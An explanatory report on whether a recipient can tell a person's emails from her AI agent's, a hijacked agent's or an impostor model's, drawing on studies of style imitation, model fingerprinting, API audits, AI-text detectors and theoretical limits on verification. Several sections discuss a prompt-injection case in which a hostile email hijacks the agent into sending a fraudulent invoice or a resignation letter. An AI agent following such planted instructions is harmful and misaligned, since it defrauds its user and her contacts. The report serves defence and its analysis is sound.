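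Later researchers tested twins more widely. *Twin-2K-500* collected answers to more than 500 questions from 2,058 Americans, including personality tests, economic choices and a pricing study. *Synthetic Personalities* puts the accuracy of twins built from these answers at about 72%, which is 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) then gave people and their twins the same new questions on many topics, and measured correlation as well as accuracy.

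*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) explains why several measures are necessary. Accuracy is the number of a twin's answers that match the person's. A correlation across people, calculated for a single task, shows whether people who answer higher than others have twins that also answer higher than other twins. A correlation across questions, calculated for a single person, shows whether the twin's answers rise and fall as the person's do. A twin of the average person could do quite well on this second correlation, since most people agree more with some statements than with others. A verifier depends on twins differing from one another as the people they represent do, and only the correlation across people shows this directly.

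*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) applied this reasoning to personality questionnaires. The models predicted people's answers, in some tests from text those people had written and in others from their actual personality scores. In many cases the predictions had a low average error but stayed close to the population average, or to what the model would have guessed for anyone. GPT-4, now an old model, was the most convincing exception, but its success was limited.

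Ben would need a different test to use a twin as a verifier. Researchers would take a set of real purchases, measure how well each one fits Maria's twin and other people's twins, and report how often a stranger's purchase passes as hers. High accuracy on a survey doesn't show how often that would happen.

### Recognizing the agent instead of Maria

If the agent's actions do not reveal much about Maria, Ben could at least try to confirm that they come from her agent. Suppose he knows that it runs on Claude and wants to check whether another model has replaced it.

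The best frontier models that Desai and colleagues tested could nearly always tell apart texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Their stated reasons were writing habits of each company's models, such as GPT's hedged claims and missing Oxford commas, and the spaces Claude puts around its dashes.

They were much worse at recognizing texts by the other eight companies' models. Even the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, got only 35% of those texts right. The three strongest detectors attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two models that anyone can download. Desai and colleagues note that this is consistent with reports of distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's outputs. An outsider could therefore produce emails that read like Claude's without using Claude.

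Ben would also miss a swap between two recent models from the same company, because the detectors usually mistake a new model for an older one. They do better with models that have been public for longer. Claude Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half of the texts from three models released before mid-2025.

A two-line payment request also gives much less evidence of which model wrote it than the stories and articles in that test. If the request read like GPT when Maria's agent runs on Claude, Ben would have a reason to call her, but she might just have changed her agent.

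### Is the service still running the same model?

Maria can test her agent's service more thoroughly than Ben can, because she can send it as many questions as she likes. Researchers developed these tests mainly to catch companies that charge for one model and secretly answer with a cheaper one.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats the problem as a hypothesis test. A language model gives each possible answer a probability. The tester first assumes that the service's answers follow the advertised model's probabilities, then rejects that assumption if the answers would be too unlikely under it.

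One approach compares each of a service's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. The tester might generate 100 answers to the same question on the copy, rank them by a statistical score, and see where the service's answer falls. If the service runs the same model, its answer should be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) develops a test of this kind.

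Honest companies make this harder by running the same model with different settings, such as hidden instructions or a different temperature, which controls how random the answers are. A dishonest company might use a substitute model for only a tenth of the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, separates the two cases with a three-step test. It assumes that a setting shifts all the answers, while a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out.

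First, it runs each answer through a trusted copy of the model and measures how surprising the words are to that copy. It then subtracts the expected total surprise from the actual total and divides by the standard deviation. If an answer's total surprise is 62, the expected total is 50 and the standard deviation is 3, the score is (62 − 50) ÷ 3 = 4.

Second, it finds the temperature that centers the scores for the whole batch on zero. This removes most of the effect of the company's settings.

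Third, the test counts the answers that still score above 3. If scores followed a bell curve, an honest service would produce such an answer about once in 740 tries. Such answers are more common in real settings, so the test sets its limit by running the trusted copy under 16 to 19 configurations.

With 200 questions, *API-TAIL* falsely flagged honest services in at most 6.9% of trials. When a substitute model gave 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, it never detected the substitute, which was an earlier version of the advertised model from the developer's own platform. Even when that substitute gave a quarter of the answers, the test detected it only 7% of the time. When the same earlier version came from another provider and gave 10% of the answers, the test detected it 69% of the time.

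The tester needs a copy of the advertised model, which rules out Claude and GPT because their developers do not release them. Other tests compare a service with its own past. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tries to do this at low cost, without access to the model's inner workings. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) repeatedly sends the same questions and accumulates evidence of change with statistics called e-values. If the model stays the same, an e-value averages at most 1, and the product of the e-values from successive rounds has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Maria could therefore check for that threshold after every round without raising the overall risk of a false alarm above 5%.

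These tests can detect that something changed, but an ordinary update can also set them off, since updates change a model's style. Ben can't run any of them on the one email he received.

### Why a hijacked agent passes

In case (d), even a perfect test for substitution would correctly report no change, because the hostile email changes what the agent reads but leaves the model behind it the same. If Maria tested the service that afternoon, its answers would follow the same probabilities as before.

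The hijacked agent would also show the other signs of its identity, because it types with the same programmed gaps between keys and writes in the same company style. Improving these methods will make them recognize Maria's agent more reliably, including when it is carrying out someone else's instructions.

The remaining option is to check the action itself. People rarely resign, so even a crude model of the user's habits would have flagged the resignation letter in OpenAI's test.

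A payment is easier to disguise. Suppose only 1% of Maria's past payment requests were to pay a new supplier more than $4,000. A rule that holds such requests for her approval would stop the $4,800 invoice in case (d) and would rarely interrupt her otherwise. But the attacker could ask for $900, or use the name of a supplier she already pays and give a new account number. A hard spending limit would cap the loss even if the request looked normal.

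A mismatch between an instruction and an action is easiest to notice for someone who can see both. If Maria asks for an out-of-office reply, the company that runs her agent has a record of the request and could notice if the agent wrote a resignation letter instead. The record is less helpful if she says "settle anything outstanding," because paying a new supplier is a plausible way to do that. Ben has no record of her instruction, so a first invoice from a new supplier looks the same to him whether Maria hired the supplier or an attacker invented it in an email.

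## Can a capable model imitate a person's writing well enough to pass?

In case (c), an attacker gets another model to write like Maria, so he does not need to hijack her agent. Suppose he has broken into a supplier's mailbox and found some of her emails. The easiest method is few-shot prompting, in which he pastes several of them into a chatbot and asks for a new email in the same style. Researchers have mostly tested this method because it takes no technical skill.

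### GPT-4o mostly fails

Zeng and Nini tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They gave it samples of one person's writing and a text by someone else, and told it to rewrite the text as if that person had written it. They did this with Enron emails, text messages and tweets, using four kinds of prompt:

- a one-sentence instruction
- instructions that GPT-4o had first written for itself after seeing the samples
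- a role as a specialist in mimicking people's language, with a list of features to copy, such as punctuation, rare words and misspellings
- "tree of thoughts," in which the model wrote three plans and five drafts, and voted on the best of each

Six verification methods then compared the imitations with the person's real writing. Three were counting methods, including LambdaG and a version of the Impostors Method, and three were neural networks, including LUAR. For every type of writing, most of the likelihood ratios favored a different author. The elaborate prompts worked no better than the one-sentence instruction. The weakest verifier, a network called AdHominem, tended to give inconclusive results.

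The verifiers were most confident about tweets and least confident about emails, which are what Ben has to check. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when six models of that generation imitated more than 400 people. The models imitated news and email better than blogs and forums, and giving them more examples helped little. This may be because formal writing has fewer personal habits for a model to get wrong.

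Some verifiers rejected GPT-4o's imitations more often than real texts by other people. On the Enron emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for imitations in relative terms, partly because LUAR did badly on the real emails. It can have rejected at most 59% of the real emails by other people, because a rate 69% higher than that is already about 100%.

Zeng and Nini found another reason, which is that GPT-4o's vocabulary was too varied. People repeat themselves. Maria might write "let me know if that works" in half her emails, while a model finds a new way to say it each time. The researchers measured this in three ways:

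- The type–token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. If a 100-word email by Maria has 62 different words and the imitation has 70, the ratios are 0.62 and 0.70.
- Compressed size is how small a file the text makes after compression. Repeated phrases make it smaller.
- Entropy is higher when a text spreads its words more evenly over a larger vocabulary.

GPT-4o's texts were more varied than the target authors' own writing by all three measures in every collection. This makes it especially hard for an imitator to pass n-gram tracing, which counts the nine-character sequences a text shares with the author's known writing. An imitation that rarely repeats the author's favorite phrases shares fewer sequences. It is less clear what LUAR and a similar network, STAR, respond to. Zeng and Nini suspect that both partly detect machine writing in general, which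 would make them reject Maria's honest agent too.

The test may somewhat understate how well GPT-4o can imitate a person's writing. The model had to rewrite an existing text, the same one for every author in a collection, so the results depend on only three source texts. Some of the original writers' habits may have survived the rewriting and counted against the imitations. An attacker who makes up an email to Ben has no other writer's habits to remove. Zeng and Nini also left the model's temperature at its default, and a lower setting might have produced more repetition.

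### Gemini 3 Pro passes by copying

Gupta and Ishihara tested six models in December 2025 and January 2026. They picked 100 of the Amazon reviewers on whom they had tested LUAR, choosing those whose reviews were most alike in style. Each model read three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and wrote a new one from scratch about a different kind of product. An imitation passed if its LUAR distance from the examples was below their threshold of 0.265.

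They used a simple prompt and a longer one that described what to imitate and forbade copying sentences. The table shows five of the six models and omits GPT-5.2 Pro, which never passed.

| Writer of the new text | Average distance from the examples | Passed | Sentences copied exactly, simple prompt | Sentences copied exactly, copying forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.300 | 32.5% | 743 | 690 |
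| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.377 | 2.5% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.490 | 1.5% | 38 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.449 | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.484 | 0% | 34 | 47 |

Except for Gemini, the models produced reviews that were on average no closer to the target than a random stranger's would be (0.371).

Gemini did better largely because it reused the reviewers' own sentences, even when the prompt told it not to. In one case it took "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part" and replaced "fitbit" with "the developers." The reviewers repeated themselves much less. Across all 100 people, there were 58 identical sentences between one half of a person's reviews and the other. Most of the other models reused fewer phrases than the reviewers did, which fits Zeng and Nini's explanation.

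Gupta and Ishihara call Gemini's method text reuse and don't count it as real imitation. The distinction matters for judging whether the model has learned someone's style, but it wouldn't matter to an attacker. Payment requests are so routine that he could build one almost entirely from Maria's old sentences, changing only the supplier, amount and account number.

Ben couldn't identify a fake request by searching his old correspondence for sentences it copied, because Maria's honest requests would repeat old sentences too. If the reviewers repeated whole sentences about unrelated products, someone who asks the same accountant to pay invoices every month probably repeats many more.

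It is hard to know how far the 32.5% applies to other people. The threshold came from reviewers in general, but the 100 targets were unusually consistent, with selected reviews only 0.131 apart on average. A verifier with a separate threshold for each person could therefore have been much stricter.

Consistent writers were easier to imitate. The more scattered a person's reviews were, the farther the imitations were from them, with a correlation of 0.66 for Gemini and 0.51 for Claude. Some of this may come from the measure itself, since scattered examples are on average farther from any new text. An unusual style did not reliably protect people from imitation. This is a problem for fingerprinting, because the people a verifier can recognize most easily may also be the easiest to imitate.

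Even the imitations that failed might have fooled Ben if he had read them without software. Zeng and Nini describe murderers who used their victims' phones to text the victims' friends and relatives. These crude imitations fooled some recipients for a time.

### GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 come close with one sample

Maier and colleagues got much better results from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They reused the data from Baumler and colleagues' study of people editing AI drafts. They gave each model one text that a participant had written alone and the participant's notes for a new one, and the model wrote 100 to 200 words. They then measured how similar the result was to a second text the participant had written alone, which the model had not seen. In their first attempt, the model had seen both texts, and its advantage over the human editors was larger.

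GPT-5.5's imitations had an average similarity of 0.649 and Opus 4.7's 0.643, close to the 0.701 for two unaided texts by the same person and well above the 0.546 for people's edited drafts. GPT-5.5 came closer to the person's style than the person's own edited draft in 79% of tasks, and Opus 4.7 did in 77%. The human editors started from a draft by an older model that had never seen their writing, so these figures compare two ways of working. The new models' texts shared little wording with the sample, which indicates that they did not match the style by copying.

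Much of the apparent contradiction with Gupta and Ishihara's results comes from what the imitations had to match. Both studies used the same version of LUAR, so converting the similarities to distances puts their results on one scale.

| | Gupta and Ishihara | Maier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Writing sample | Three reviews, about 2,100 words | One short text |
| Text to write | A review of about 700 words | 100–200 words for a personal occasion |
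| Source of the content | Invented by the model | The person's own notes |
| Distance between real texts by one person | 0.131 for the people imitated, 0.197 for all reviewers | 0.299 |
| Distance of the best model's imitations | 0.300 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 0.351 (GPT-5.5) |
| Distance of Claude's imitations | 0.377 (Opus 4.5) | 0.357 (Opus 4.7) |

The two Claude models' imitations were nearly the same distance from their targets. Opus 4.7 looks far more successful mainly because real texts by the same person were also far apart in the second study. Those texts were much shorter, and someone's apology may not sound much like their wedding vows. An average pair of real texts from Maier and colleagues' study would have failed Gupta and Ishihara's threshold of 0.265.

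The models probably improved too. The average distance fell from 0.449 for GPT-5.2 to 0.351 for GPT-5.5, a large change even allowing for the different tasks. The notes may also have helped by giving the newer models real details from the person's life. The studies differ in too many ways to say how much each factor contributed.

They also report different measures. Gupta and Ishihara counted how many imitations passed a threshold, while Maier and colleagues reported averages, which do not show how many would pass. Their published effect sizes suggest that the similarity scores have a standard deviation of about 0.1. If scores for real texts vary as much and both sets of scores follow bell curves, a rough estimate is that a verifier relying on this similarity would have an equal error rate of nearly 40% against GPT-5.5.

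Ben's emails are closer in length to these texts than to a 700-word Amazon review, so the more worrying result is probably the better guide for him. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are also no longer the best models, and their successors may well imitate a person's writing better.

### Opus 5.5 can imitate some people from memory

For some targets, an attacker may not need any samples of their writing. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, only the name of a Reddit account and the forum it posted in, and asked for two comments in that user's style. They then asked Opus 5.5 who had written each comment, and counted the imitation as a success if it named the target for at least one.

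They had already asked the model how familiar it was with each account, and tested whether it could recognize the account's real comments.

| Accounts | Imitations attributed to the target |
|---|---|
| Familiar, and recognized from real comments | 74 of 166 (45%) |
| Familiar, but not recognized | 9 of 219 (4%) |
| Recognized, but not familiar | 5 of 31 (16%) |
| Neither | 0 of 149 |

Being familiar with a username was therefore not enough. The model also had to know the user's writing well enough to recognize it.

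This test's weakness is that the same model wrote and judged the comments. If Opus 5.5 associates a user with a favorite topic or pet phrase, it can put that into the imitation and then identify the user by it, while the user's friends might see a caricature. A better test would use LUAR or human readers to compare the user's real comments with both the imitations and comments by other people in the same forum.

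Maria has published too little for this to work. But another of Ben's clients might write a popular blog or post on Reddit every day, and someone might be able to imitate that client without having seen any of their private emails.

### Training a model on one person

An attacker with hundreds of Maria's emails could also fine-tune a model on them, adjusting its internal numbers until it tends to produce text like hers. In principle, this could correct habits that prompting doesn't, such as the overly varied vocabulary. Gupta and Ishihara cite two studies from 2024 that found fine-tuning effective for personalized writing.

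However, they did not test it themselves, because they expected criminals to prefer easier methods. Wang and colleagues left it out because most people supply too few samples and because a separate model for every user would be expensive. Those are good reasons for a company with millions of users, but they matter less to a criminal with one target and a stolen mailbox. Zeng and Nini also left it out because they considered it too demanding, so their conclusion that verifiers resist impersonation applies only to prompting. They add that newer methods may need little data or computing power.

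Earlier work that Gupta and Ishihara cite also suggests that imitations succeed much more often when an attacker optimizes them against a verifier.

### Can a detector catch what the style check misses?

A good imitation of Maria's style may still look like machine writing, so Ben could check both whether the text matches her style and whether software wrote it.

Maier and colleagues tried the second check on their imitations. For each kind of machine text, they trained a simple classifier on LUAR embeddings to separate it from human text, and tested the classifier on people not in the training data. They also tried to separate the texts by length alone.

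| Text compared with unaided human writing | AUC, LUAR embedding | AUC, length only |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts by o4-mini | 0.999 | 0.818 |
| The same drafts after people edited them | 0.971 | 0.565 |
| Imitations by Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.952 | 0.517 |
| Imitations by GPT-5.5 | 0.931 | 0.880 |

So the embedding still separated the imitations from human writing quite well, even though they were nearly as similar to the target as a real text was. Both results can hold because similarity is a single number, while the classifier can use all 512 numbers in the embedding. Some of those may differ between people and machines without changing the overall similarity much.

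Maier and colleagues conclude that the classifier recognized GPT-5.5 mostly by the length of its texts, which would mean that an attacker could evade it by asking for a longer or shorter email. But a classifier trained only on Opus 4.7's imitations, whose length barely helped to detect them, had an AUC of 0.913 on GPT-5.5's. This suggests that the two models share habits of style that would make GPT-5.5 detectable even at a different length.

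Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial detectors in the versions available in June 2026. It collected 495 passages by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all written before ChatGPT's release. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read five passages by an author and wrote a new one of about 500 words in the same style. For comparison, each model also wrote on the same topic from a short, ordinary prompt.

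| Detector | Human text flagged as AI | Ordinary AI text missed | Imitations missed | Imitations of scientists missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 29% |

Asking a model for a particular author's style was enough to get many more texts past detectors that caught almost everything else. Epoch AI counted "mixed" verdicts as misses. If it had counted them as detections, Pangram would have missed 6% and GPTZero 9%.

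Pangram missed 20% of Gemini's imitations but only 5% of Claude's and 5% of GPT-5.5's. Gemini may have copied human sentences again, as the earlier Gemini 3 Pro did with the Amazon reviews, but Epoch AI did not check for this. Copying would matter for Ben because copied sentences would help an email pass both the style check and the detector. If an email passes the style check 30% of the time and the detector 10% of the time, it would pass both only 3% of the time if the two checks fail independently, but copying could make that rate higher.

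Epoch AI also did not measure whether the imitations resembled their targets. Its results show how often an imitation passes as human, which is easier than passing as a particular person.

Detectors have improved since then. Desai and colleagues ran Pangram 4.1 and several frontier models on more than 36,000 documents. Pangram and Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the entirely AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one. The test did not focus on imitations of individual authors, so it is unclear how much of the weakness that Epoch AI found remains.

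The documents were also about 750 words long on average, far longer than a request to pay an invoice.

### The same check stops honest and hostile agents

A good detector would still leave Ben with a problem, because software also writes Maria's honest emails in case (b). The texts in Desai and colleagues' test that most resemble these emails combine human ideas with AI prose. The best closed models labeled that prose as AI 77% to 81% of the time, and software had probably only polished many of the texts they missed. An email that the agent composed from a one-line instruction should be easier to detect.

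The alternative is to accept machine text as long as it sounds like Maria. She could give her agent some of her old emails to imitate, which many people will want to do anyway so that their messages don't all sound like Claude's. But an attacker with the same emails can have his own model imitate them too.

The table shows what would happen under each policy if the detector made no mistakes and every imitation passed the style check.

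| Email | Ben rejects all machine text | Ben accepts anything in Maria's style |
|---|---|---|
| Maria wrote it herself | Accepted | Accepted |
| Her agent wrote it in the agent's usual style | Rejected | Rejected |
| Her agent wrote it in her style | Rejected | Accepted |
| An outsider's model imitated her | Rejected | Accepted |
| Her hijacked agent wrote it in her style | Rejected | Accepted |

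Neither policy separates the honest agent from the outsider's model. Moving the threshold or combining the checks does not help, because both emails are machine text in Maria's style. If the two models are the same and were given the same emails, they are equally likely to produce any given sentence, so the wording cannot show which one wrote it.

Imitations are imperfect in practice, so a strict threshold could help Ben tell Maria's honest agent from an outsider. Her agent may have thousands of her emails to learn from, while an outsider has only a few, so the agent's imitation might be closer. But Maier and colleagues' models came fairly close with a single sample, and Wang and colleagues found that more samples helped older models little. An outsider who has broken into Maria's mailbox would have as many emails as her agent. The hijacked agent in case (d) has the same samples as the honest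 one because it is the same agent.

Detectors may also flag honest people more readily than impostors. In Maier and colleagues' test, the classifiers separated AI drafts that people had edited from human writing more easily (AUC 0.971) than they separated the imitations (0.952 and 0.931). The drafts came from an older model, so this might change with a newer one. But Maria could spend several minutes putting an AI-drafted email into her own words, and Ben's software might flag it more readily than a fake.

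Rejecting machine text makes most sense where Maria has no reason to send any. She and Ben could agree that she will always write payment requests without AI, and that he will call her about any that look machine-written. Her agent could still handle the rest of their correspondence. Payment requests are only a few lines long, so writing them would take her little time, but a detector can't judge such short text reliably. An attacker could also type the request himself, perhaps copying a sentence or two from her old emails, and the detector would correctly classify it as human-written.

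## What is a match worth to the person checking?

Suppose Ben's software separates writers as well as the best program in Gupta and Ishihara's test on Amazon reviews. That program's average same-author and different-author distances were 2.46 standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them gives an estimated equal error rate of 10.9%. The estimate assumes that both sets of distances follow bell curves, which would give an AUC of 0.959, close to the measured 0.961.

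Such a verifier accepts 89% of genuine emails and rejects 89% of forgeries by ordinary strangers. How useful that is to Ben depends largely on how many forgeries he receives.

### 109 false alarms for one forgery

Assume that 1 in every 1,000 emails Ben receives in his clients' names is a forgery. On average, the software would sort them like this:

| | Passed | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 999 genuine emails | 890 | 109 |
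| 1 forgery | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The software correctly classifies 89% of both genuine and forged emails. Because genuine emails are far more common, it refuses about 109 of them for every 0.9 forgeries it catches, so more than 99% of its refusals are mistakes.

If Ben calls the client about each refusal and a call takes five minutes, he spends about nine hours on the phone. With $4,800 at stake, that might be worth it. But if only 50 of the 1,000 emails ask for money, including the forgery, Ben could call about all 50 in just over four hours and catch nearly every forgery without any software.

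The software is more useful if Ben runs it only on those 50 emails. He then makes about six calls, which take half an hour, and misses 11% of forgeries by ordinary strangers. At $4,800 per forgery, the misses cost him an average of about $525 per 1,000 emails, but he saves nearly four hours. The real cost would probably be higher, because the 11% comes from 700-word reviews and a payment request is much shorter.

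### How far a pass should move Ben

Ben can multiply the odds that an email is genuine by the likelihood ratio of the check's result. For a pass, that ratio is the share of genuine emails that pass divided by the share of forgeries that pass, or 89 ÷ 11, which is about 8. If the odds were 999 to 1 before the check, they are about 8,100 to 1 after a pass.

A pass multiplies the odds that the email is genuine by the same factor, whatever odds Ben gave it beforehand. Suppose the email comes from an unfamiliar address and gives a new account number, so he thinks it is as likely to be fraudulent as genuine. A pass raises the odds to 8 to 1, but that still leaves an 11% chance of fraud, so he should call.

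A pass is weaker evidence if the forger imitates Maria. Gemini 3 Pro's imitations of the reviewers passed about a third of the time, and GPT-5.5's imitations of short personal texts implied an equal error rate of nearly 40%. The table shows what those rates would mean for Ben.

| Forger | Genuine emails passed | Forgeries passed | A pass multiplies the odds by | A refusal divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
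| Ordinary stranger | 89% | 11% | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Imitator who passes a third of the time | 89% | 33% | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| Imitator as good as GPT-5.5 | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the second row, the software passes a third of the imitations, so the multiplier for a pass could never exceed 3, even if the software passed every genuine email. A refusal is still fairly strong evidence of forgery, because the software refuses the other two-thirds of the imitations.

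Ben doesn't know which kind of forger he faces. If he thinks half of forgers are ordinary strangers and half are imitators from the second row, their average pass rate is 22%, and a pass multiplies the odds by about 4.

He also loses information if he looks only at whether an email passed. With the same bell curves, an email at the average same-author distance of 0.197 has a likelihood ratio of about 21 against ordinary strangers. An email at 0.27, just inside the equal-error threshold of 0.284, also passes, but its ratio is only 1.6, so it should barely change his mind.

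A stricter threshold makes each pass stronger evidence but much rarer. In Patel and colleagues' test on ChatGPT requests, with thresholds that admitted 1% of strangers, four of the six systems passed only 16% to 20% of genuine requests, and the other two passed 8% and 15%. For the best four, a pass multiplies the odds that a request is genuine by 16 to 20, at least twice as much as in Ben's example. A refusal divides those odds by only about 1.2, because the systems refuse most genuine requests too. At those rates, Ben's software would refuse 800 to 840 of the 999 genuine emails. A one-to-one check would probably do better.

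### Three passes can be worth less than one

Suppose Ben receives three emails in a thread and all of them pass. Against an imitator who passes a third of the time, multiplying the likelihood ratios gives 2.7 × 2.7 × 2.7, or about 19.7, but this assumes that each forged email has a separate one-in-three chance of passing.

But one model probably wrote all three forgeries from the same samples of Maria's writing. At the opposite extreme, the model could still pass a third of the time overall if it imitated a third of people so well that every email passed, and failed every time with everyone else.

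| Assumption about the forger | Three genuine emails all pass | Three forgeries all pass | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each email has a separate chance | 71% | 4% | 19 |
| The model always passes for a third of people | 71% | 33% | 2.1 |

In the second row, three passes are worth less than the 2.7 Ben got from one, because a forger who passed on the first email was certain to pass on the later ones, while a genuine sender might have failed.

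The truth is probably in between. Gupta and Ishihara found that Claude's imitations of a small subset of reviewers fell among or close to those reviewers' real reviews, while most of its other imitations stayed apart. More consistent reviewers were also significantly easier to imitate for five of the six models, so switching models between emails doesn't make a forger's results independent either.

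Genuine emails can be related too. If Maria answers three emails from her phone in a hurry, all three may look unlike her usual writing, and three refusals would be much weaker evidence of fraud than they seem. Ben's firm could avoid these errors by testing the software on whole threads. The firm would measure how often three emails by one person all pass, and how often three imitations by one model all pass, instead of deriving those rates from single emails.

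### A limit on every verifier

Better software would improve these numbers, but only up to a limit that depends on how different the two sources are. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) measures that difference with the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest gap between the two sources' probabilities for any one event, such as a text containing a semicolon. TV is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

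In this invented example, Maria's own emails and a forger's differ only in how they end.

| Ending | Maria | Forger's model |
|---|---|---|
| "Thanks, M" | 60% | 40% |
| "Thanks!" | 30% | 30% |
| "Best, Maria" | 10% | 30% |

The largest gap is 20 percentage points, so the TV is 0.2. A verifier that accepts only "Thanks, M" passes 60% of Maria's emails and 40% of the forgeries. If it also accepts "Thanks!", it passes 90% and 70%. The gap is 20 points both times, and no other rule can widen it. The proof for any verifier takes three steps:

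1. At a given threshold, the verifier divides all possible emails into those it accepts and those it refuses. Call the accepted ones *A*.
2. The genuine accept rate is the probability that Maria writes an email in *A*. The forged accept rate is the probability that the forger produces one in *A*.
3. TV is the largest gap between the two sources' probabilities for any set of emails. Since *A* is one such set, the genuine accept rate minus the forged accept rate cannot exceed TV.

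A verifier that decides some cases at random does no better, because its gap is an average of the gaps for fixed rules. The proof holds however the verifier works, so it covers a panel of linguists as well as a neural network. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) expresses the same limit as a minimum average error of (1 − TV) ÷ 2, which is 40% in this example.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a matching limit on AUC:

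AUC ≤ 0.5 + TV − TV²/2

The formula comes from plotting the genuine accept rate against the forged accept rate as the threshold changes. The AUC is the area under this curve, which lies in a square of area 1. Since the genuine rate can exceed the forged rate by at most TV, the curve cannot enter a triangle in the top left corner. The triangle has a right angle between two sides of length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting this from 1 gives the formula.

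With a TV of 0.2, the AUC cannot exceed 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The best verifier for the three endings has an AUC of 0.63, so a particular case may fall short of this limit. To pass 90% of genuine emails and only 1% of forgeries, a verifier needs a TV of at least 0.89. NIST's targets for biometric logins, accepting 95% of genuine attempts and one impostor in 10,000, require a TV of about 0.95.

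Sadasivan and colleagues note that the two sources can be one person and a model trained to mimic that person. They expect better models to bring the sources closer together, which would lower the ceiling. Their evidence comes from small networks trained on an artificial language and from four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model. Measuring TV directly for real text is impractical because there are too many possible texts, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. This grouping can hide most of what makes someone's writing distinctive.

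The formula also gives the minimum TV for an observed AUC. Maier and colleagues trained a classifier that separated Claude Opus 4.7's imitations from people's unaided writing with an AUC of 0.952, which is possible only if the TV is at least 0.69. So when Maria writes her own emails, the limit probably still leaves room for a useful verifier, but Ben may struggle to find one that is good enough for short emails.

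### The reply that more samples help

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the limit in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* but argue that it is too pessimistic when a verifier can examine several texts from the same source. A TV of 0.1 caps the AUC at about 0.6 for a single text, but the TV between two collections of texts approaches 1 as the collections grow, unless the sources are identical.

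In the example with three endings, about 35 independent emails would reduce both error rates to roughly 5%. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the number of texts needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the sources, so halving that distance roughly quadruples the number of texts.

In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two texts instead of one raised the AUC from 0.73 to 0.97. This gain is surprisingly large, because adding two independent scores that followed bell curves would raise the AUC to only about 0.81. One possible explanation is that the same passages appeared in both training and test pairs, which would make the test too easy. Existing detectors also improved greatly in their tests as texts got longer, from about 0.5 to 0.9.

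Sadasivan and colleagues respond that independent samples may not be available, because the sentences in a document are related and a teacher can't ask a student for several versions of an essay. Chakraborty and colleagues also proved a version of their result for related samples, in which the verifier needs more samples when they are more closely related.

This reply helps someone investigating an account with hundreds of posts. It helps Ben much less, because a forger needs only one email to succeed, and Ben has to decide about the $4,800 before he has 35 emails.

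### When the agent and the forger use the same model

Both sides agree that if a forger gives the same version of Claude the same old emails and instructions that Maria's agent has, the total variation distance (TV) between the forger's output and the agent's is 0.

If Ben's software passes 95% of the agent's emails, it also passes 95% of the forger's. The AUC is 0.5, and every result has a likelihood ratio of 1. Checking a thousand emails would not help, because their likelihood ratios would still multiply to 1.

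Real copies would rarely match this closely. The forger might write slightly different instructions, leaving a TV distance of, say, 0.02. By Chakraborty and colleagues' scaling, Ben would then need around 3,500 emails, about 100 times as many as at 0.2. A difference that small could also come from Maria changing her agent's settings.

To tell the two apart, the person checking needs the agent's emails to include something the forger cannot produce. This could be private knowledge, such as a delivery date that Maria mentioned to Ben on the phone and later gave to her agent. The date works only while the forger doesn't know it, and once the agent puts it in an email, anyone who reads Maria's mailbox can learn it. *Optimal Strategies Against Generative Attacks* (2020) mathematically analyzes this kind of contest between an attacker and a verifier, including how much data the attacker needs and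 how much collecting more data helps the verifier.

Maria and Ben could instead agree on a secret in advance. If they choose a random four-digit code, a genuine email always contains it, while a forger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. The TV rises from 0 to 0.9999, and a correct code multiplies the odds that the email is genuine by 10,000, compared with 8 for passing the style check.

*Authentication theory and hypothesis testing* (Maurer, 2000) treats a secret key in the same statistical terms and gives limits on how well a forger can do against a sender and receiver who share one. *Authentication Over Noisy Channels* (Lai, 2009) explains that a message must carry enough information about the key to convince the receiver, but this leaves less of the key unknown to anyone who intercepts the message. Maria's four-digit code is an extreme case, because one email reveals all of it.

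A secret code doesn't protect Ben in case (d) if the agent holds it, because the hijacked agent can attach it to the attacker's request. If only Maria knew the code, the hijacked agent couldn't attach it, but she would have to approve each payment herself.

### Errors that fall on some clients more than others

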